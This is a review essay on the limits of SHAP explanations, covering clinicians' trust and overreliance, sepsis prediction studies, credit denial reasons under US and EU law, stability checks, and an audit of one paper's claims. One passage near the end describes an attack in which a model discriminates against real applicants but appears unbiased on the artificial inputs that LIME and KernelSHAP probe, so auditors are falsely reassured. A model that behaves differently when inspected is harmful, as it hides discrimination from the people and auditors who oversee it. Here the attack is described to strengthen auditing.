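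To produce scores within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them, then checked the estimates against slower KernelSHAP calculations. For most versions, the two methods agreed on the most important feature at least 80% of the time. They agreed only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the version based on similar cases with a different prediction. The rise in confidence is more troubling because these two versions raised it most, and participants evidently couldn't tell that the top bar was often the wrong one.

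The study also tested whether the usual benchmarks for explanations predict how people respond to them. One benchmark removes features in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Others measure how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, or how concentrated they are in a few features. None of these measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations concentrated in a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to read, were associated with lower confidence. The version in the last row of the table had the most concentrated scores and did best on a benchmark that adds features back, yet participants found it one of the most confusing.

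This is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as evidence that an explanation is clear. The study doesn't show which benchmark predicts better decisions, because no version clearly led to better decisions.

### Trust, acceptance and correct decisions

Most research on clinicians doesn't measure whether their decisions are correct. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), over 80% of the studies it covers use methods such as SHAP that explain a model after it is trained, and the studies typically have fewer than 25 participants. Trust and confidence tend to rise, often along with mental effort.

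In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heartbeats "increases trust" in the prediction. They had all read the same prepared reports. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before, and nobody tested whether the reports helped the cardiologists recognise a wrong prediction.

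Interviews with heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggest that such trust comes from seeing expected features ranked highly, which is why many participants liked SHAP. One clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and others asked for the normal range of each measurement. An explanation that matches expectations gives some reassurance about the model in general but very little about the case at hand, because SHAP will rank sensible features highly for a model that relies on them even when the model's prediction is wrong.

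In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, a controlled experiment from 2025, 63 surgeons and physicians received a system's advice on which blood products to prescribe before an operation. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than when it came alone or with a SHAP plot. Trust, satisfaction and perceived usability correlated with acceptance. But accepting more advice helps patients only if the advice is good, and a persuasive explanation could increase acceptance of bad advice just as much.

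*Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, published in July 2025, suggests how large this problem might be. Clinicians saw predictions of whether patients needed to go to hospital, explained with SHAP or one of two other methods. They generally rated SHAP the most understandable and the most useful for acting on. On average, they followed the system's predictions 86% of the time. A thesis by Orlowska on what appears to be the same study, with COVID-19 patients, adds that only half of the predictions were correct. If both figures refer to the same cases, the clinicians followed 86 of every 100 predictions, at most 50 of which were correct, so they must have followed at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

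This is strong evidence that clinicians relied too much on the predictions, but weak evidence that SHAP caused it. No group saw the predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell whether clinicians would have followed wrong predictions just as often without SHAP.

Experiments with other kinds of explanation also give little reason to expect that explanations protect against errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The drop reflects both the bad predictions and the explanations, so it shows only that the explanations failed to prevent the harm. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on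 a *Nature Medicine* experiment with primary care physicians and lay people, in which adding an explanation to a recommendation sometimes did more harm than good, possibly because people find explanations persuasive whatever they contain.

Some explanations may encourage people to check AI advice. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tracked the gaze of people reading chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, they looked back and forth between it and the image more often, especially if the explanation pointed to something they could verify in the image. They also rejected wrong advice somewhat more often, although the researchers treat that result only as context. A SHAP plot gives its reader less to verify, because a doctor can check a lactate value but can't tell from the patient's condition whether lactate should have added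 0.3 to the score.

Nobody has yet shown that explanations improve patients' health in the operating room, where they might matter most urgently. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) found that SHAP was the dominant explanation method in that field, but found no prospective trial comparing how AI with explanations and AI alone affected outcomes around surgery. They also point out that doctors already act on readings from devices such as pulse oximeters without following how the devices calculate them, because experience has shown that the readings help. Experience could justify using a prediction model in the same way, with or without SHAP.

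### Sepsis models in intensive care

Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows that most medical uses of SHAP are far from a treatment decision. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies that predict death or other outcomes for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 use an explanation method, most often SHAP. The explanation usually ranks features across all patients, as in the hypertension study. Few studies connect the explanation to a risk threshold, a treatment decision, the behaviour of clinicians or the daily work of a hospital.

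With a risk threshold, doctors would, for example, move a patient to closer monitoring when the predicted risk exceeds 20%. Choosing that threshold requires knowing whether about 20 in 100 patients with that prediction die, and what closer monitoring costs and achieves. SHAP scores don't provide this information, because they add up to the prediction whether or not it is accurate. Only 38 of the 75 studies reported any check of predicted risks against observed ones, and only three evaluated a model prospectively.

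The features that came up most often include age, lactate, signs of organ failure and exposure to vasopressors, which are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Vasopressors show why such a ranking is a poor guide to treatment. Doctors give them to the sickest patients, so a good model will predict a higher risk for patients who receive them. Withholding the drug because of its high score could kill a patient.

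Agreement among these studies is also less reassuring because 69 of the 75 used versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records. If many of them rank lactate near the top, they may be finding the same pattern in overlapping groups of patients. Patterns from one database don't always hold in another. One XGBoost model for patients with liver injury had an AUC of 0.856 in internal tests and 0.880 on an older version of MIMIC, but only 0.697 on a different database. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how they analysed their data.

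In studies that compared the models directly with standard severity scores, the models usually predicted outcomes better, with a median gain in AUC of 0.108. Their explanations, however, have no demonstrated use, as some researchers acknowledge. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, states that it did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use the SHAP output.

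### The duty to explain a denied loan

A hospital can choose whether to show an explanation with a prediction, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that denies credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons" for the denial. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), these notices are meant to reveal discrimination, let applicants correct errors in their data, and show them how to get approved in the future. Companies commonly compute SHAP or LIME scores and turn the features with the largest scores into standard phrases for the notice.

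Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered or scored, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Revisits Adverse Action Notice Requirements When Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this applies to complex models. The first, from May 2022, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on black-box models, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons for Taking Adverse Action*. Under the second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking a reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the denial.

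The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the bureau's position is that guidance that goes beyond the law is unlawful, and that lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden on companies. Some lawyers had objected to the 2023 circular from the start. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) argued that it created legal uncertainty and that the bureau had issued it without public input.

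The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the act and the regulation in place. A lender therefore still has to give specific and accurate reasons, whatever kind of model it uses. Enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits will continue to shape what lenders have to do, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

If the reasons in a credit denial letter must describe factors that the lender actually scored, interventional SHAP is safer, because a letter based on conditional SHAP might name a feature that the model never uses. The main reason can still change with the background data used for comparison, so a lender that wants to defend its letters should fix that data in advance and keep a record of it.

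### When retraining changes the reason

Even with a fixed method, the main reason given for a denial can depend on chance in training. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications, each with five income features (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) correlated at 0.7 and three unrelated features. They trained 25 XGBoost models and compared each applicant's top reasons across them. Among the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason varied by model for 43.2%, and the top two reasons were unstable for 71.8%.

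The applicants were simulated, and the design makes disagreement likely because five of the eight features measure nearly the same thing. The published figures also don't show how often two randomly chosen models would disagree. That rate could be much lower than 43.2% if one differing model out of 25 is enough to count as disagreement. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which affected 10.8% of the denied applicants. A letter citing "insufficient income" in both cases would remove that disagreement and still be quite specific.

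Tests on real credit data gave varied results, but they compared average importance rankings instead of the reasons for individual decisions. The Lending Club rankings mentioned earlier were stable. In data on credit-card customers in Taiwan, monthly bills were so closely related that two of them still swapped places 16% of the time after Caraker and colleagues averaged 25 models. Swapping two successive bills would hardly matter to a customer, but swapping income with a record of missed payments would matter, because the customer might dispute one and accept the other.

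According to the paper, averaging the scores of the 25 models in the simulated loan decisions gave everyone a stable top reason, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases. But apparently only one such average was computed, which was also the problem with the 50 breast cancer models. Testing stability properly would require training a second set of 25 models and comparing the two averages.

Caraker and colleagues recommend the averaged ranking as a defensible basis for such letters, but it may not fit the single model that made the decision. A lender can solve this problem by basing the decision on the average of the 25 models' predictions. By the additivity axiom, the average of an applicant's 25 interventional scores for a feature equals the feature's score in the averaged model, as long as the scores keep their signs and all use the same background and output. The averaged scores then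 give the letter a stable reason that also applies to the actual decision.

### A reason for the decision and advice for the next one

An accurate reason can still be useless to someone who wants a loan. Cheon and colleagues give a small example with two features, age and savings, in which the most accurate model makes these decisions:

| | Savings below 60,000 | Savings of 60,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
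| **Under 60** | Denied | Approved |
| **60 or over** | Denied | Denied |

Of the 160 people in the example, 40 are in the approved group, so the average output is 0.25. For a 65-year-old applicant with low savings, knowing either feature is enough to lower the expected output to 0, and knowing both leaves it there. Age and savings therefore each score −0.125, and a denial letter would list them as equally important. Both reasons are true, since either would have led to a denial by itself, but saving more would not get the applicant approved.

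Half of the 160 people have high savings, so a 40-year-old with low savings gets a score of −0.375 for savings and +0.125 for age. This applicant's letter would also give low savings as a reason, but here saving more would lead to approval. Applicants can't tell from their letters whether saving more would get them approved. This is a practical consequence of Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that scores don't reliably show how a prediction responds to a change.

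Cheon and colleagues propose a different number for this purpose, the responsiveness score:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Here Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes that the applicant could make to feature j, including any changes in other features that would follow. The score is the share of these changes that lead to approval. Age can't be changed at will, so it scores 0. An applicant can build a longer account history but will be older by then, which the calculation takes into account. In the example, savings score 1 for the 40-year-old and 0 for the 65-year-old.

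An XGBoost model denied credit to one person in a public credit dataset. The four features with the largest SHAP scores included age and the share of available credit in use, but no change to any one of the four would have led to approval. Only two features could have done so, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, and neither was among the four. In a dataset of home-equity credit lines, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations contained no feature that could change the outcome by itself.

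Responsiveness scores also have limits. They count possible changes regardless of how hard they are, so doubling one's income may count as much as getting a small raise. If every feature scores 0, the applicant may have no way to get approved, or may need to change two features at once. A change that would lead to approval may not make the applicant any more likely to repay, and the lender may retrain the model before the applicant reapplies.

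A letter that listed only features applicants could change would not give the reasons that the law requires. If the model lowered older applicants' scores because of their age, a 65-year-old would never learn this from such a letter, though a notice should reveal it if one of its purposes is to expose discrimination. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whose outcome can't change and alerting developers or regulators. The alert is a good idea, but these applicants still have a right to know why the lender turned them down. A good letter would give the reasons for the decision, taken from the model that made it, and separately list any changes that the lender has checked by running the model again.

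### What the EU AI Act asks for

European law is moving towards a similar duty. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, including credit decisions. The explanation must cover the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so it doesn't require SHAP scores, and a list of them may not be enough.

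Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and requires their instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that create risks. Caraker and colleagues argue that importance rankings that change with retraining count as such a circumstance, though this is their reading, not a regulator's. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. If SHAP plots made doctors more confident but not more accurate, a hospital that added them to comply with Article 13 could find it harder to comply with Article 14.

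The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" and entitles people to information about the logic behind them. Those rules seldom cover predictions shown to a doctor, because the doctor still makes the formal decision, even if the doctor follows the model nearly every time.

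## Checks that separate supported from unsupported claims

Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Readers can do this for a single paper in four steps:

1. Copy out each sentence that draws a conclusion from the scores.
2. Decide what kind of claim it makes. If it fits two kinds, choose the more demanding one.
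3. Look in the paper for the checks that this kind of claim needs.
4. If a check is missing or failed, see whether a more modest sentence would still be true.

| Claim | Minimum checks | What a failed check implies |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim based on scores | The paper names the output, value function and background data. The model predicts new cases better than chance and better than a simple rule. | The score has no definite meaning, or the ranking may describe noise. |
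| Model: "X contributed most to the predictions" | Enough computation to keep sampling error small | The order may change when the software runs again. |
| Model: "The model doesn't use X" | Column permutation: shuffle each column separately and recompute the scores | The model may use X after all. |
| Ranking: "X matters more than Y" | Several retrained models and their flip rate | The paper should report a tie or rank a group of features. |
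| Response: "A higher X would raise the prediction" | Direct querying: change X and run the model | The score reflects a comparison with other cases. |
| Data: "X carries information about the outcome" | A shuffled-label control, a refit without X and its correlated features, and a test on new data | The score may come from noise, or other features may hold the same information. |
| Causal: "Changing X would change the outcome" | A trial, a study design that deals with confounding, or other outside corroboration | X is at most a hypothesis to test. |

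Claims about how a model's output responds to a change in a feature are easy to overlook because they often look like descriptions of a plot. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), age has a score of −0.22 for a patient aged 43 and 0 for one aged 53. A doctor might conclude that the model's output for the first patient would be 0.22 higher at age 53. That conclusion is guaranteed only if the model is additive.

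### Rankings from models that predict nothing

SHAP ranks features even when a model has learned nothing useful. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* (Akaydın Gültürk and Genç, 2026) studied 225 women with cancer of the womb lining, 59 of whom had high-grade tumours. A model that used blood counts and ratios linked to inflammation had an AUC of 0.533. To see what chance could produce, the researchers shuffled the tumour grades among the patients and repeated the whole modelling process. About a quarter of the shuffled runs had an AUC at least that high.

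They also computed SHAP scores for a tree model with the same inputs. The ratio of eosinophils to lymphocytes, two types of white blood cell, ranked first with a mean absolute score of 0.425. In a second model, with clinical variables, albumin ranked second with 0.338. The clinical variables predicted better than chance, but readers couldn't tell this from the scores. The evidence that the blood-cell ratio is weakly associated with grade (AUC 0.626 when tested alone) comes from comparing patients directly, not from the SHAP ranking.

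### Shuffled-label controls

A feature can get a high score from noise, even in a model that predicts well. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) examined 199 neoantigens, short pieces of mutated tumour protein that a cancer vaccine might teach the immune system to recognise. In laboratory tests, 129 of them had provoked an immune response. The study trained twelve types of model to predict which ones had, using seven features. Three of the features are categories: the gene the piece comes from (173 genes), the type of HLA molecule that displays it on the cell surface (31 types) and the type of tumour (16 types).

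SHAP scores for these features conflicted across model types. The gene received 68.7% to 81.7% of the total score in the five types that assign each gene its own weight, but at most 3.7% in the six tree-based types, where HLA ranked first with 36.9% to 59.7%.

González suspected that the gene's score came from the number of genes. Most genes occur only once in the data, so a model can use a gene's weight to memorise the outcome of a single neoantigen. SHAP then correctly reports that the weight moves the prediction a lot. To test this, he used a shuffled-label control:

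1. Shuffle the entries of the three categorical columns among the neoantigens. Each gene occurs as often as before but no longer has any link to the outcome.
2. Refit the model and recompute each feature's share of the total score.
3. Repeat this five times and average the shares.
4. Divide the feature's real share by its average shuffled share. A ratio near 1 means that the feature scores no higher than noise.

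This control requires refitting the model, whereas column permutation keeps the original model. A team can instead shuffle the outcomes, as in the endometrial study. This removes every link between the features and the outcome but preserves the correlations between features.

| Type of model | Gene's real share | Real share divided by shuffled share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 81.7% | 1.04 |
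| Neural network | 71.8% | 1.01 |
| Support vector machine | 70.7% | 1.45 |
| Linear model fitted by gradient descent | 69.1% | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression | 68.7% | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.4% | 0.95 |

The gene failed the control in every model in the table except the support vector machine. González draws no conclusion from that exception because the support vector machine's shuffled runs varied implausibly little. HLA passed in all six types of tree-based model, with ratios from 2.31 to 4.30. In the models that give each gene its own weight, HLA failed too, with an average ratio of 1.03.

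That last failure is misleading. When González removed HLA as well as the gene, all twelve types of model became less accurate, including those in which HLA had failed the control. HLA may have failed because the shares have to add up to 100%. If the gene takes about four-fifths of the total in both the real and the shuffled runs, a useful feature's share can't be much higher in the real runs. So a failed control means the score is no evidence for the feature, but the feature may still be informative.

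Five shuffles are also too few for a formal test, because a meaningless feature has a one-in-six chance of scoring higher on the real data than in any of the five shuffled runs. With 19 shuffles, the chance falls to one in twenty.

### Refitting without a feature

A more direct way to find out whether a feature adds information is to remove it, train a new model and compare the errors on new cases:

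importance of j = error of the model trained without j − error of the full model

SHAP divides a fixed model's predictions among its features, while refitting the model without a feature measures accuracy and lets the remaining features make up for the missing one. In the neoantigen study, González used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two outcomes, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing the gene lowered the average over the twelve types of model only from 0.719 to 0.714, but removing HLA as well lowered it to 0.629.

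*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this check and related ones. In its simulated example, the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Suppose all features have a variance of 1. In a perfect model, the mean absolute score of x₁ is twice that of x₃. A model trained without x₁ can partly reconstruct x₁ from x₂, so its squared error rises by only 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44, compared with 1 for a model trained without x₃. If x₁ and x₂ are both missing, the error rises by 4.

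Researchers should also remove correlated features as a group. If two columns are exact copies, removing either one doesn't hurt the model's performance, and a reader might wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma* gives an example in which bilirubin enters liver models both directly and as part of composite scores. Dropping only the bilirubin column and refitting leaves much of the same information in the model. For genetic data, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends combining correlated features by biological pathway.

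The size of the increase in error is more informative than its p-value. When Burk and colleagues removed the unrelated feature x₄ from a random forest, the error rose by only 0.004, compared with 0.75 for x₁, but the p-value for x₄ was still about 2 × 10⁻³³. A likely reason is that random forests by default consider fewer features at each split when they have fewer columns, which makes the smaller model slightly worse whichever column is missing. Replacing the column with a shuffled copy would avoid this.

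The software also offers a conditional test, which replaces a feature with values that are plausible given the other features. This test correctly found no clear evidence for x₂ (p = 0.11) or x₄ (p = 0.40). Users can measure importance for one fitted model, for a training method across resampled data, or for the best possible prediction in the population. These options correspond respectively to claims about the model, rankings and the data.

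*MinShap* (2026) stays closer to the Shapley formula. It measures how much accuracy improves when a feature is added in different orders, but keeps the smallest improvement instead of the average. A feature and its exact copy would both get zero, because each adds nothing when it comes after the other.

### A refit that confirmed the top feature

*Interpretable Machine Learning of Hydrogen Production from Reactive Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (Truong and Trinh, 2026) used 45 computer simulations of polyethylene reacting with oxygen. Its models forecast a running total of hydrogen 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) ahead. In a random forest, the total so far had a mean absolute score of 21,002, and simulation time came second with 414.

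The researchers then repeated the process without the ten candidate features derived from the hydrogen record. The random forest's typical error rose from about 300 to about 16,700. Including the hydrogen record also cut the error by more than 93% for the other tree-based models and for a Gaussian process, a flexible method that fits smooth curves. These results strongly support the hydrogen record's first place in the SHAP ranking.

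The rest of the feature ranking lacks that support. Bond energy ranked sixth of seven features in the random forest but first of five in the XGBoost model that the researchers explained after removing features. Its score was 19,555, almost as high as the hydrogen total's in the first model. But this XGBoost model's error was about 16,500, four times that of a rule that repeats the current total.

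The top feature, the current hydrogen total, also has a built-in advantage because the future total equals the current total plus any new hydrogen. A model that forecasts only the new hydrogen would reveal more about the chemistry.

### When different methods agree

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends supplementing SHAP with LIME and permutation importance. Agreement among these methods is useful if the problem that worries the reader could have made them disagree.

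Akaydın Gültürk and Genç compared the SHAP ranking of their clinical model with permutation importance and with an elastic net, a regression they had chosen before the analysis. In a tree model, age had the highest SHAP score (0.668), followed by albumin (0.338) and the tumour marker CA-125 (0.315). The regression's standardised coefficients were 0.612 for age, 0.248 for CA-125 and −0.086 for albumin. For a normally distributed feature in a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP score is about 0.8 times the size of the standardised coefficient, so albumin would score only about 0.07. The regression therefore supports ranking age first but not ranking albumin second.

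The agreement about age doesn't mean that age predicts grade among women with the same type of tumour. Of the 59 high-grade tumours, 39 were not of the common endometrioid type, and several of the rarer types are high-grade by definition. Patients with the rarer types were also about ten years older. Among women with endometrioid tumours, the clinical model had an AUC of 0.390, no better than chance. Age probably helped the models mainly by indicating tumour type, and both methods accurately reflected a pattern that came from mixing the types.

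Agreement with experts can mislead in the same way. According to Létoffé and colleagues, some researchers suggest that experts in the field should assess SHAP results. In an earlier version of the endometrial analysis, the researchers misread a high-ranking variable as recording a negative test for hormone receptors. It meant that nobody had ordered the test, which happened more often with the rarer tumour types. The ranking was stable across resampling and matched clinical expectations, and the researchers found the mistake only by going back to the source coding.

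Methods can also share a technical flaw. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that SHAP, like several other methods, permutes features without regard to whether the model must then extrapolate. In the earlier example, the model is g = 11x₁ − 10x₂, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the outcome equals x₁. The mean absolute SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ have a ratio of 11 to 10. If the features have a variance of 1, shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 242 and shuffling x₂ raises it by 200. Both SHAP and permutation importance give x₂ nearly as much importance as x₁, but a model trained without x₂ would predict equally well.

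LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial rows. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attackers trained a model that discriminates against real people but shows no bias on artificial rows, so both methods produced explanations that hid the discrimination. An auditor who relied on the agreement between them would be falsely reassured.

Disagreement between two methods also needs careful interpretation, because they may calculate different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and backgrounds, and finally measuring the sampling error of each. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these steps.

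### What a reporting checklist can catch

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, which is not an agreed standard. Besides the output, background and value function, authors who follow it would describe the features and any grouping, the sampling method, the axioms that hold, and the random seeds and sampling error. They would also include a test that randomises the model or the data, measure how faithful or stable the scores are, and list the known problems that apply.

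They also list three statements from applied papers that no standard method supports without strong added assumptions:

- The feature caused the prediction.
- Raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score.
- The feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

The first is defensible if it refers only to the numbers entered into a model, as Janzing and colleagues argued, but many readers will think it is about the world.

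The checklist mainly makes scores reproducible. It doesn't include the model's accuracy on new cases or the flip rate after retraining. It also lets authors randomise the model instead of the data, so the neoantigen study could have met all ten items without showing that its top feature scored no higher than noise.

### When a simpler model is enough

When the question is about the data, SHAP is unnecessary if a model that people can read directly predicts new cases about as well as an opaque one. In the neoantigen study, linear discriminant analysis had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.760, compared with 0.718 for XGBoost. These scores varied by about 0.1 between test sets, so they don't prove that the linear model is better, but they give no reason to prefer XGBoost. XGBoost did best with single-split trees, which make the model additive.

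SHAP results can give researchers a reason to try a simpler model. *Pangenomic and machine learning approaches to divergent pathogenic strategies*, a review of bacteria that infect birds, notes that a few genes or mutations seem to carry most of the signal in XGBoost models. It recommends comparing these models with sparse logistic regression and shallow trees.

A readable model can't replace an explanation of an opaque one already in use, such as the model that denied someone a loan. It may also be less accurate. In the hydrogen study, linear regression had five times the random forest's error on the test simulations. This difference matters for forecasting, but the linear model would have been enough to show that the current hydrogen total dominates.

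A readable model still needs the other checks. In the neoantigen study, it was the linear models that gave large weights to meaningless gene names, and a table of their coefficients would have looked just as convincing.

### An audit of one paper

The SHAP section of Truong and Trinh's paper is a good test case because it reports its methods carefully and includes a refit to compare with the SHAP scores. The table lists the section's claims in order, omitting general definitions and sentences that only point to figures. "Reword" means the claim would be true if worded more modestly, and "reanalyse" means it needs another calculation.

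| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP explains the best-performing model of each case. | Reword | The best models were a Gaussian process and a neural network. The scores come from a random forest and XGBoost, as the paper soon explains. |
| Mean absolute scores give a "model-faithful importance ranking". | Reword | They rank average contributions. A feature that the model relies on can still score zero. |
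| XGBoost is the best tree-based model without the hydrogen record. | Reword | This holds for the initial test that the researchers used to choose the model. On average over the five repeated tests, another tree model, CatBoost, did slightly better. |
| The scores are interventional, with 100 training rows as background and 14,459 test rows explained. | Supported | A reader knows what the scores mean, although 100 rows is a small sample. |
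| The hydrogen total scores fifty times as high as the next feature. | Supported | This describes the model, and retraining is unlikely to reverse so large a gap. |
| Its dominance explains the model's high accuracy. | Reword | The refit supports this. The scores don't measure accuracy. |
| The other features only refine a forecast that is already nearly correct. | Reanalyse | Repeating the current total gives 14 times the random forest's test error. A model trained on the hydrogen total alone would show what the others add. |
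| The score of the hydrogen total rises with its value. | Supported | This describes the plot. |
| The hydrogen record therefore drives the forecast more as a simulation progresses. | Unsupported | If a model just repeated the current total, the score would rise in the same way, although the model's reliance on the total would never change. |
| The hydrogen total and time interact most strongly. | Supported | This holds for path-dependent scores on a sample of 2,000 rows. |
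| Without the hydrogen record, bond energy ranks first. | Supported | This describes one XGBoost model. |
| The models rely on energies because these respond to the breakup of the polymer. | Reword | SHAP explained only one of the models, and the reason comes from chemistry. |
| Potential energy has the strongest main effect. | Reanalyse | This uses path-dependent scores, while the ranking with bond energy first uses interventional ones. Both need the same value function. |
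| Sharp steps in the plots fit a signal that switches on as the polymer breaks down. | Reanalyse | Tree models always produce steps. Response curves from the neural network would be a better test. |
| The scores describe the model, not causes, and correlated features need a joint reading. | Supported | Both cautions are correct. |
| The refit corroborates the dominance of the hydrogen total. | Supported | Errors rose sharply without the hydrogen record. |
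| The explained models "track their case winners closely". | Unsupported | With the hydrogen record, the errors are close (302 and 268). Without it, they are 16,539 and 6,756. |
| With the hydrogen record, every capable model learns essentially the same mapping. | Unsupported | At a temperature left out of training, the random forest explained 86% of the variance and the neural network 99.9%. |
| Without it, no feature dominates and no model beats repeating the current total. | Supported | The first part describes the XGBoost model, and the accuracy of all eight models supports the second. |
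| SHAP gives a "mechanistic explanation" of why the two cases differ. | Unsupported | SHAP divides up the outputs of two different types of model. The refit accounts for the difference in accuracy. |

The paper's main finding passes the audit because it is based on the refit. A supported conclusion for the SHAP section would be: "The random forest's forecasts depend mainly on the hydrogen total so far, and models trained without the hydrogen record forecast worse than a rule that repeats that total."

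## How much of the published work is affected

Thousands of papers use SHAP, and an audit like the one of the hydrogen paper would take hours for each. Any estimate of the overall damage therefore has to come from reviews, which record a few facts about each of many papers.

### How common SHAP is

SHAP is the dominant method in studies that explain their models. Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed 44 articles published from 2017 to 2023 in highly ranked journals, all of which used explanation methods for predictions from numerical data. Of these, 35 used SHAP. Ten came from civil engineering, eight from healthcare, six from energy research, five from finance and four from environmental research. For medicine, Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*,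 describe SHAP as by far the most widely used method of its kind.

But many machine-learning studies don't explain their models at all. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 65 studies used an explanation method, 21 of them SHAP. Of the 169 kidney disease studies in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, only 16 reported any such method and seven of those used SHAP, so the limits of SHAP can't have harmed most of the 169. By contrast, most of the sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed explained their models, usually with SHAP.

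Citation counts give only a rough idea of how much published work is affected. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reports that the paper that introduced SHAP had 12,740 citations on Google Scholar by May 2023. In a July 2026 lecture, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) put the combined citations of four papers at more than 120,000. The four include the original papers on SHAP and LIME, but also an article by Cynthia Rudin that argues against explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions.

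Many papers cite SHAP without using it. Wang and colleagues screened more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found that only 150, about one in five, had used either method. At that rate, the 12,740 citations would correspond to about 2,700 papers that had used SHAP by spring 2023. The true number could easily be half or twice that, because other fields may cite SHAP for different reasons.

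### What business researchers conclude from the scores

The same screening is the most direct evidence of what researchers conclude from SHAP scores. It included 150 papers from 2018 to 2024 that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 109 were in leading journals, and the other 41 included preprints. Wang and colleagues judged that 42% of the 150, or about 63 papers, drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. The share was nearly the same in the larger sample in the later version of their study.

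They found three main types of conclusion:

- **Direction:** a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, because its score is positive or negative.
- **Comparison:** one feature matters more to the outcome than another, because its score is larger.
- **Selection:** a few features matter most to the outcome, because they have the largest scores.

One of their examples, a study by Park and Kim, treats SHAP scores as a guide to which smartphone features customers prefer. Another, by Jiang and colleagues, concludes that customers with a large value for a high-scoring feature are more likely to leave a company. A third, by Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda, presents the scores as showing what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advises managers to plan services accordingly. Berger goes further and recommends machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary least squares,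 the standard way to fit a linear regression.

The advice to hotel managers is causal, since it assumes that changing the service would change guests' satisfaction. The conclusion about departing customers could be a claim only about the data. Wang and colleagues count both, so the 42% doesn't measure how common either kind of claim is.

If the 150 papers were a random sample of business research that uses these methods, the true share would probably lie between 34% and 50%. That range accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in sorting the papers. Sorting them is difficult because a sentence such as "price reduces satisfaction" can describe either a model's output or real guests.

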